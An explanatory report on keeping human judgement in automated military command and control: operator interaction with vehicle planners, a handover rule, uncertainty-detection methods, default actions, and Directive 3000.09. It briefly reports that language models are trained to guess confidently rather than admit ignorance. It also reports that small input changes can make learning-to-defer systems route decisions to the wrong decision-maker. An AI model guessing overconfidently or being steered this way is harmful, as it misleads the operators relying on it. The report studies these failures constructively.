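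Operators limited to one quantity had to keep switching between goals they wanted to pursue together. They changed the function an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for operators who could combine quantities. Clare and colleagues think the switching probably led to the forbidden attacks, though they could not rule out poor training or inexperience.

People who could combine quantities also rated their performance and confidence highest, although they scored no better on the mission as a whole. More control over a planner may therefore make people more confident in its results without improving the results, which could encourage automation bias.

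Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes one plan better than another. In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft and were told to maximise target value and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface with a fixed function. The participants said afterwards they had also considered risk and other factors. Their plans may have been worse than the machine's, or better by a standard the experimenters did not score.

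### Factors the planner has no variable for

As with the planner that ignored risk in the earlier example, new weights change only how much the existing variables count. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is a plan's value on variable *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight, the difference between the scores of plans A and B is:

*S*(A) − *S*(B) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub>(A) − *x*<sub>i</sub>(B))

No choice of weights can make the planner respond directly to a factor that is not among the *x*<sub>i</sub>, because that factor does not appear in this formula. New weights can help by luck when the missing factor is correlated with one that the planner measures. For example, giving more weight to saving fuel may lead the planner to choose slower speeds, which also make vehicles harder to hear.

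OPS-USERS has no variable for the condition of a vehicle's sensors. Suppose fog covers the fixed-wing aircraft's camera as it passes over a cell with a 40% chance of containing a target. The planner treats the whole cell as observed and lowers the probability to zero, although it should stay at 40%. If the operator responds by giving more weight to area covered, the aircraft will fly over more ground and the planner will wrongly mark more cells as empty.

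An operator who suspects that the camera is faulty can add a search task for those cells. This works around the false map, but the auction may give the task to the same aircraft, because its bid depends on its position and schedule, not on whether its camera works. The operator has no direct way to send the helicopter instead. One participant in the objective-function experiment complained of a similar problem: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

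None of the simulated experiments tested such a fault, because the software assumed perfect sensors. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) does report outdoor flight tests in which failures affected the system.

A newer version of the bundle algorithm, by Guillet, Grand and Lesire, would give the operator more options by allowing one participant in the auction to bid on behalf of another. Control can then range from fully decentralised to fully human. In the fog example, an operator could enter a very low bid for the aircraft with the bad camera, and the helicopter would win the task. The planner would not need any information about the fog. In simulations of robots sharing out tasks, the auction still reached agreement, but these simulations do not show whether people intervene at the right moments.

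Interactive machine learning, in which a system learns from people's corrections while they use it, might let staff introduce a missing factor in ordinary language. McDowell and colleagues present a vision for future Army headquarters, not an experimental result, in which an officer tells a planner that "the enemy has weaponized trees, so avoid trees when possible". They also want staff to compare plans so that the software can learn which features staff prefer. To follow the officer's instruction, the software would have to know where the trees are and work out how much extra risk or delay to accept to avoid them. A mistake in either step could produce a plan that appears to follow the instruction but doesn't.

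### How often to ask the operator

Every request for approval takes time that the operator also needs for identifying targets, answering messages and approving weapons. If reviewing a plan takes ten seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take up a third of the operator's time, while prompts every two minutes take up about 8%. In the experiment with fixed intervals, Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen the whole system's performance. The nine good collaborators coped better and were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop.

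In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts themselves, anywhere from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 62% of the missions. They tended to lengthen the interval when it started at 30 or 45 seconds and to shorten it, possibly out of boredom, when it started at 120 seconds.

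With the dial, operators were about equally busy whichever interval they started with, but their performance did not improve overall. Missions that began with prompts every 30 seconds still had the worst results for finding and tracking targets, even though operators opened the planning screen about equally often in all three conditions. The interruptions may have caused some of the harm even when operators ignored them. The missions also differed, though the researchers meant them to be equally difficult.

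There may be no single best replanning interval, because different parts of a mission benefit from different intervals. Maere, Clare and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking.

Frequent requests for approval can also lead operators to approve out of habit. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reviews an experiment with unmanned combat aircraft in which operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct. At higher levels of automation, they then approved more attacks on things that were not targets.

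The prompts can also fail to appear in unanticipated situations. OPS-USERS prompts the operator when its objective function scores a new plan higher than the current one. If fog blocks a camera's view, neither score changes, so the operator gets no prompt. Operators can open the planning screen at any time, but they have to notice the problem without help, and they may be less likely to do so just after handling 20 routine prompts.

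### Delegating by plays

People can also steer a team of vehicles by calling a play, which, as in team sports, is a set of actions agreed on in advance. Clare and colleagues describe Playbook, a system by Miller and colleagues that groups the common tasks of unmanned vehicles into plays and offers them to the operator as templates. In a play called "coastal sweep", for example, the vehicles might search a coast from north to south and leave one vehicle with any boat they find. The operator would name the coast and the planner would work out which vehicle does what, so one instruction would replace a series of search tasks and changes of priority.

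Plays save time during the mission because people have done much of the thinking beforehand. Operators can also rehearse plays, so they know what the vehicles will do when they call one. Clare and colleagues report that Playbook worked in an experiment, but warn that a fixed set of plays may be too limiting in complex and uncertain C2 missions, since the operator cannot tell the planner anything that the plays leave out.

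A play can change the goal as well as the tasks. An ambulance service could write a "major incident" play that holds a third of its crews in reserve and stops the dispatch software from minimising average arrival times. A dispatcher could call the play within seconds of hearing about a train crash, without adjusting any weights. The service would have to foresee that its goal might change this way, but not the particular crash.

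Plays that depend on few assumptions are likely to be useful in the widest range of unanticipated situations. "Return to base" or "stop and keep watching" could be the right response to fog, jamming or an unfamiliar enemy weapon, and the operator could call either play before knowing which of these had caused the problem. How much harm such a play does depends on what it interrupts. The operator can usually pause a search for a few minutes, but a vehicle that stops following a hostile target may not find it again.

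## Deciding when the machine should hand a decision to a person

Calling a play takes seconds, but someone first has to notice that one is needed. Designers can leave that to the operator or program the machine to request help. A machine that requests help needs a rule for when to hand over a decision to a person.

### A simple rule

Here *p* is the probability that the machine's decision is right, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of asking (delay and interruption) and *h* the person's error rate. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking has one of *c* + *hL*. The machine should therefore hand over when:

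(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*

If *L* is 100, *c* is 2 and *h* is 0.05, the expected loss from asking is 7, and the machine should hand the decision to a person when *p* is below 0.93.

Suppose that in a new situation the machine reports a confidence of 0.99 but its true accuracy is 0.60. It calculates an expected loss of 1 for acting and 7 for asking a person, so it acts, even though the true expected loss of acting is 40.

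If a short deadline raises the person's error rate to 0.30, the expected loss from asking rises to 32, and the machine should hand over only when *p* is below 0.68. At a true accuracy of 0.60, asking still reduces the expected loss by 8, compared with 33 when the person has more time. If the person's error rate rose above 0.38, the machine should act on its own, even though it would be wrong 40% of the time.

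Designers have to estimate the operator's error rate, *h*, from the cases that the machine hands over, which are usually harder than average. An operator who errs in 5% of all cases may err in far more of these. Designers who use the overall rate will set the threshold too high and send people decisions that the machine would handle better.

### Getting a better estimate of the machine's accuracy

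Researchers have developed several ways to warn that a machine may be wrong. Each depends on an assumption that an unanticipated situation can break.

| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Model's scores, plus labelled test cases | Probability of being right | None strictly, but on similar cases about 90% of answers rated 90% are right | A score means the same in use as in the tests |
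| Novelty detection | New input, plus a record of familiar ones | Novelty score and alarm | A chosen rate of false alarms on familiar inputs | The change affects something the detector measures |
| Conformal prediction | Model's scores, labelled test cases and a tolerated error rate | Set of possible labels | The set contains the right label at a chosen average rate | New cases and test cases come from the same source |
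| Learning to defer | Past cases with the right answer and a person's answer | A decision or a referral | With enough data, close to the best split of cases | The cases and the person's skill have not changed |

#### Calibrated confidence

A neural network classifying an aircraft might give the labels "hostile" and "harmless" raw scores of 4 and 0. The usual formula converts these to a probability of e<sup>4</sup> ÷ (e<sup>4</sup> + e<sup>0</sup>), or 98%, that the aircraft is hostile. If the network is right less often than its probabilities imply, engineers can divide every score by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers the 98% to 88%. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit labelled cases they kept out of training.

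The same temperature applies to every input, so a track unlike any in the test set would also get 88% if its scores were 4 and 0. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that this kind of calibration became less accurate as inputs moved further from the training data.

Language models can decline to answer, but their training may discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. In terms of the handover rule, such a test penalises asking as much as being wrong. To illustrate the effect, OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. They answered similar shares correctly (24% and 22%), but the first got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the second got 26% wrong and declined 52%. With the penalties used above, the first model's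 expected loss would be about 75 per question and the second's about 30.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. Newer models may behave differently, but a model that is better at solving problems is not necessarily better at recognising the ones it can't solve.

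#### Novelty detection

A novelty detector measures how far a new input is from familiar ones, without having to rely on the machine's confidence in its own answer. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how features vary together. Suppose that speed and height have a correlation of 0.9 among familiar aircraft, because those that fly higher tend to fly faster. A new track is 1.5 standard deviations above average in speed and 1.5 below average in height. Each reading is ordinary, and the track's distance from the average would be only 2.1 if speed and height were unrelated. With the correlation, the distance is 6.7, which is extremely unusual. A detector can therefore catch some of the new combinations of familiar conditions that people find hard to spot.

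A detector that measures how far an input is from its training data cannot catch a change in something it does not measure. If an enemy bomber copies an airliner's speed, height and route, the detector will measure only a small distance from known airliners, although the correct label has changed. Detectors also react to differences that don't matter. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues argue that many detectors flag inputs that are hard to classify or have unusual features, which does not necessarily mean the inputs are new. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

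Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If it raises an alarm for 1% of familiar tracks and 80% of new ones, and one track in 1,000 is new, only about 7% of its alarms will be genuine, and a crew may learn to ignore them.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a model's scores into a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one. For each labelled test case, engineers record one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right label. With 99 cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, they sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.70, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30 for a new case.

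If a track gets 96% for "hostile", only that label remains and the machine can act. If it gets 55% for "hostile", 35% for "airliner" and 10% for "friendly military", both "hostile" and "airliner" remain and the machine hands the decision to a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) used this approach with a language model that proposed a robot's next steps. The robot asked for help when more than one step remained.

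The set contains the right label at least 90% of the time if the new case could equally well have been one of the test cases. This rate is an average over all cases. If 1% of aircraft do not answer the identification signal, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still be right 90% of the time overall, as long as they are right for 91% of the others. In the earlier jamming example, where 29% of cases change type, the guaranteed rate could fall from 90% to 61%.

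The right label may also be missing from the list. If a pilot is defecting, no combination of "hostile", "airliner" and "friendly military" describes the situation. The system could not warn of this by returning an empty set, because at least one of three probabilities that add up to 100% is always above 30%.

Prinster and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *WATCH*, which monitors a stream of cases, adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm at severe ones. This suits a dispatch system that handles thousands of calls better than it suits a battery, because the monitor can detect a change only after a run of changed cases.

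#### Learning to defer

The other methods estimate whether the machine is likely to be wrong, but a handover helps only if the person is likely to do better. In "learning to defer", a model trains on both the right answers and a person's past answers, so it can learn which cases to refer to that person.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to breast-cancer screening. On past British scans, their system reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual readings by two doctors, without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. The scans were of a familiar kind, and the system could learn from many examples of doctors' decisions. C2 organisations rarely have such records, especially for crises.

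An enemy may also try to influence which decisions the machine hands to a person. Montreuil and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, showed that small changes to the inputs could send cases to the wrong decision-maker or too many cases to the same one. They also developed a defence, but only against input changes of limited size.

Designers can combine these methods, but alarms that use the same radar data may all miss the same problem. A disagreement between two kinds of sensor, or between a target record and a public map, is a useful extra trigger because it does not depend on the model.

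### Handing over in time

The aircraft approaching the missile battery covers 10 kilometres a minute. If the crew has to decide by the time it is 20 kilometres away, they have four minutes from the first detection at 60 kilometres. If the machine keeps trying to identify the aircraft and hands over the decision only at 30 kilometres, they have one minute.

Suppose asking at once carries a loss of 7, as in the first example, and asking late a loss of 32. If the machine has a probability *r* of settling the question without help, waiting has an expected loss of 32(1 − *r*), so waiting is better only when *r* is above about 78%. Designers can also have the machine warn the crew early without transferring the decision, so that the crew can start looking at the track while the machine continues working.

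People also need time to regain situation awareness, and research on automated driving suggests how much that time varies. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no urgency. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A designer who measured only the time to grasp the wheel would underestimate how long a safe handover takes. A commander who has to reconstruct where several units are, and why, will probably need longer than a driver who can see the road.

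The right display can help a person decide sooner. For a doubtful aircraft, the crew needs to see the time left, the readings that triggered the alarm, the checks that failed or were never made, and what the machine will do if nobody answers. The Patriot crew in 2003 saw a missile symbol, but a note that the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes would have shown them that the missing reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. A plot of height over time might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* see that the airliner was climbing. The display should present such evidence before the machine's recommendation, since seeing the recommendation first can influence the crew's assessment.

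### If nobody answers

The machine also needs a default action in case the operator is busy, confused or cut off, but no single default is safe in every situation.

| Default | Where it limits harm | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The track is a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder | The track is an anti-radiation missile, which may kill the crew |
| Continue | Software is balancing electrical load, and stopping could cause a blackout | The machine is acting on a false track or an outdated target record |
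| Withdraw | A search aircraft's camera has failed over empty ground | A convoy turns back from an outpost that will run out of supplies |

An enemy who learns what a system does by default when it loses contact with its commander can exploit that by jamming the link. Jamming would stop a battery from firing if its default is to hold fire, and would remove human control if its default is to continue firing.

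Loss of contact is therefore also evidence about whether a track is hostile. Suppose that 20% of doubtful tracks are hostile, and that contact fails ten times as often during an attack as at other times. When contact fails, the probability that the track is hostile rises to about 71%. If a wrongful shooting is nine times worse than a successful attack, as assumed earlier, the battery should fire only when this probability exceeds 90%, so it should still hold fire. A commander defending a crowded hospital against missiles might weigh the harms differently and decide to fire.

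Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by adding a less drastic default. A battery could move its radar or switch it off, and a drone could keep watching from a distance. But the battery cannot use its radar to guide a missile while the radar is off, and the drone uses fuel while it circles.

### Degrading gracefully and finding extra capacity

Graceful degradation can warn the operator earlier. The proposed unmanned boat, for instance, would report how hard it was compensating. Cowen and Williams add that operators need training to interpret such reports, and that contingency plans should allow for what the automation cannot observe. Their boat can measure the current but cannot inspect its own propeller, so the operator may learn that something is wrong without learning the cause.

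Even after a warning, someone has to deal with the event that caused the decline. David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering, calls the ability to do this graceful extensibility. In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), he assumes that every unit has a limited capacity to adapt and that events will eventually exceed it. A unit that has used up this capacity is saturated and cannot respond to further demands. To avoid a collapse, the unit or its neighbours must notice the risk early, and the neighbours must have spare capacity to help.

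The London Ambulance Service did something like this on 27 October 1992, when control room staff began asking local stations to choose crews. They could not have done so if the service had closed the stations' offices to save money.

A handover can also overload the person who receives it. Suppose a machine makes 600 decisions an hour and normally refers 5% of them to a person, who spends 30 seconds on each, or 15 minutes an hour in total. If jamming makes 40% of the decisions too uncertain for the machine, it refers 240 cases an hour, which is two hours of work. The machine could group these cases and ask only whether the enemy is jamming the identification signal. A neighbouring headquarters could also take some of the cases if it had spare staff and a working link.

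Woods's theory consists of general principles drawn from studies of many organisations, so it does not specify how much spare capacity a particular headquarters should keep. Spare staff look wasteful on an ordinary day and help only in events that are hard to predict.

### Changing the human role with risk and urgency

Several proposals would adjust the amount of automation during an operation. All of them would have people do more when the stakes are high and machines do more when time is short. This leaves open what to do in the hardest case, when the stakes are high and time is short.

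Cowen and Williams prefer approval to veto because it keeps the operator involved, but they make an exception when there is almost no time to respond. They also suggest starting a new weapon with human approval during testing and early use, then moving towards more autonomy in stages. Experience in familiar conditions could justify more autonomy, but it would not show how the weapon would behave in new ones.

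Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a model called SYNTHComm, in which a person must approve decisions once a situation crosses a set escalation threshold. High-risk operations would involve people more deeply, while urgent ones could use more autonomy with safeguards. The model also includes decision logs that investigators can check. But when an aircraft that may be an airliner is one minute from an air-defence battery, the decision is both high-risk and urgent, and the essay gives no rule for choosing between more human involvement and more autonomy.

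Sharma and Pursiainen use more criteria, including the complexity of the task, the consequences of an error and the operator's mental workload. Their scheme puts people in command during unexpected events, but this depends on someone recognising that an event is unexpected, which is the problem the detection methods are meant to solve. Sharma and Pursiainen also draw on international standards that call for engineers to verify that people can take control in time, and for non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For example, a separate limit on how many missiles a battery may fire would still work if the classifier was wrong about every track.

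The handover rule offers one way to handle a case that is both urgent and dangerous. High stakes raise *L*, so the drawback of interrupting someone matters less, but a short deadline raises *h*. The choice then depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right in the time available. If neither is reliable, the commander needs a default that limits the harm from both kinds of error. These proposals are arguments about design and are not supported by tests against surprises.

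### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes courses of action therefore appears to fall outside it, although Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear whether the directive covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

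The directive chiefly requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". "Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

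The directive does contain a handover rule. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The rule would stop a drone that had not found its target before its authorised time ran out. If the Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado had been firing automatically, the rule would not have stopped it, because the aircraft was within range and the software had assigned it the wrong label with high confidence.

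The directive also covers surprises more directly, by including "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" in its definition of failure and requiring developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines minimising these as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a system cannot comply by never firing. Testers must use realistic conditions, include an enemy who adapts, and analyse unexpected behaviour. The operator's display must clearly show the system's status, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

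Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces start using them. The exceptions include:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

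These weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for design and testing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

#### The revisions of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending during that period. The requirements above come from the January 2023 text, and a reissue may change them.

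The memorandum calls for robustness, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". It also defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It does not set a minimum level for either.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a separate change, the military's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine. People currently initiate actions, but the doctrine envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This describes the department's practice, which the 2023 directive does not make a general requirement.

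### Whether the required judgement is effective

Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that its displays and the operators' training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. A developer could meet this requirement by demonstrating that operators understand the display and can stop the weapon. That would show that operators have an opportunity to judge, but not how often they would judge correctly in a new situation. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, had full authority over whether to fire and still shot down an airliner.

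Trials to test whether handovers work would have to use operators who did not know that a surprise was coming, because operators who expect a fault would appear more alert than they would be after months of routine work. Experimenters could measure how often the machine handed over a decision, how long the operators took to understand the problem, and how often they then chose correctly. They would also need a group that worked without the machine's advice, to check whether the handover made people's decisions better or worse.

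Systems also need monitoring after they enter use, because their surroundings and their operators' habits change. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles.

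Those principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey is also too small to estimate how common the problem is. But without monitoring, a department could not tell whether the machine's accuracy and the operators' error rate still matched the figures used to set the handover threshold.
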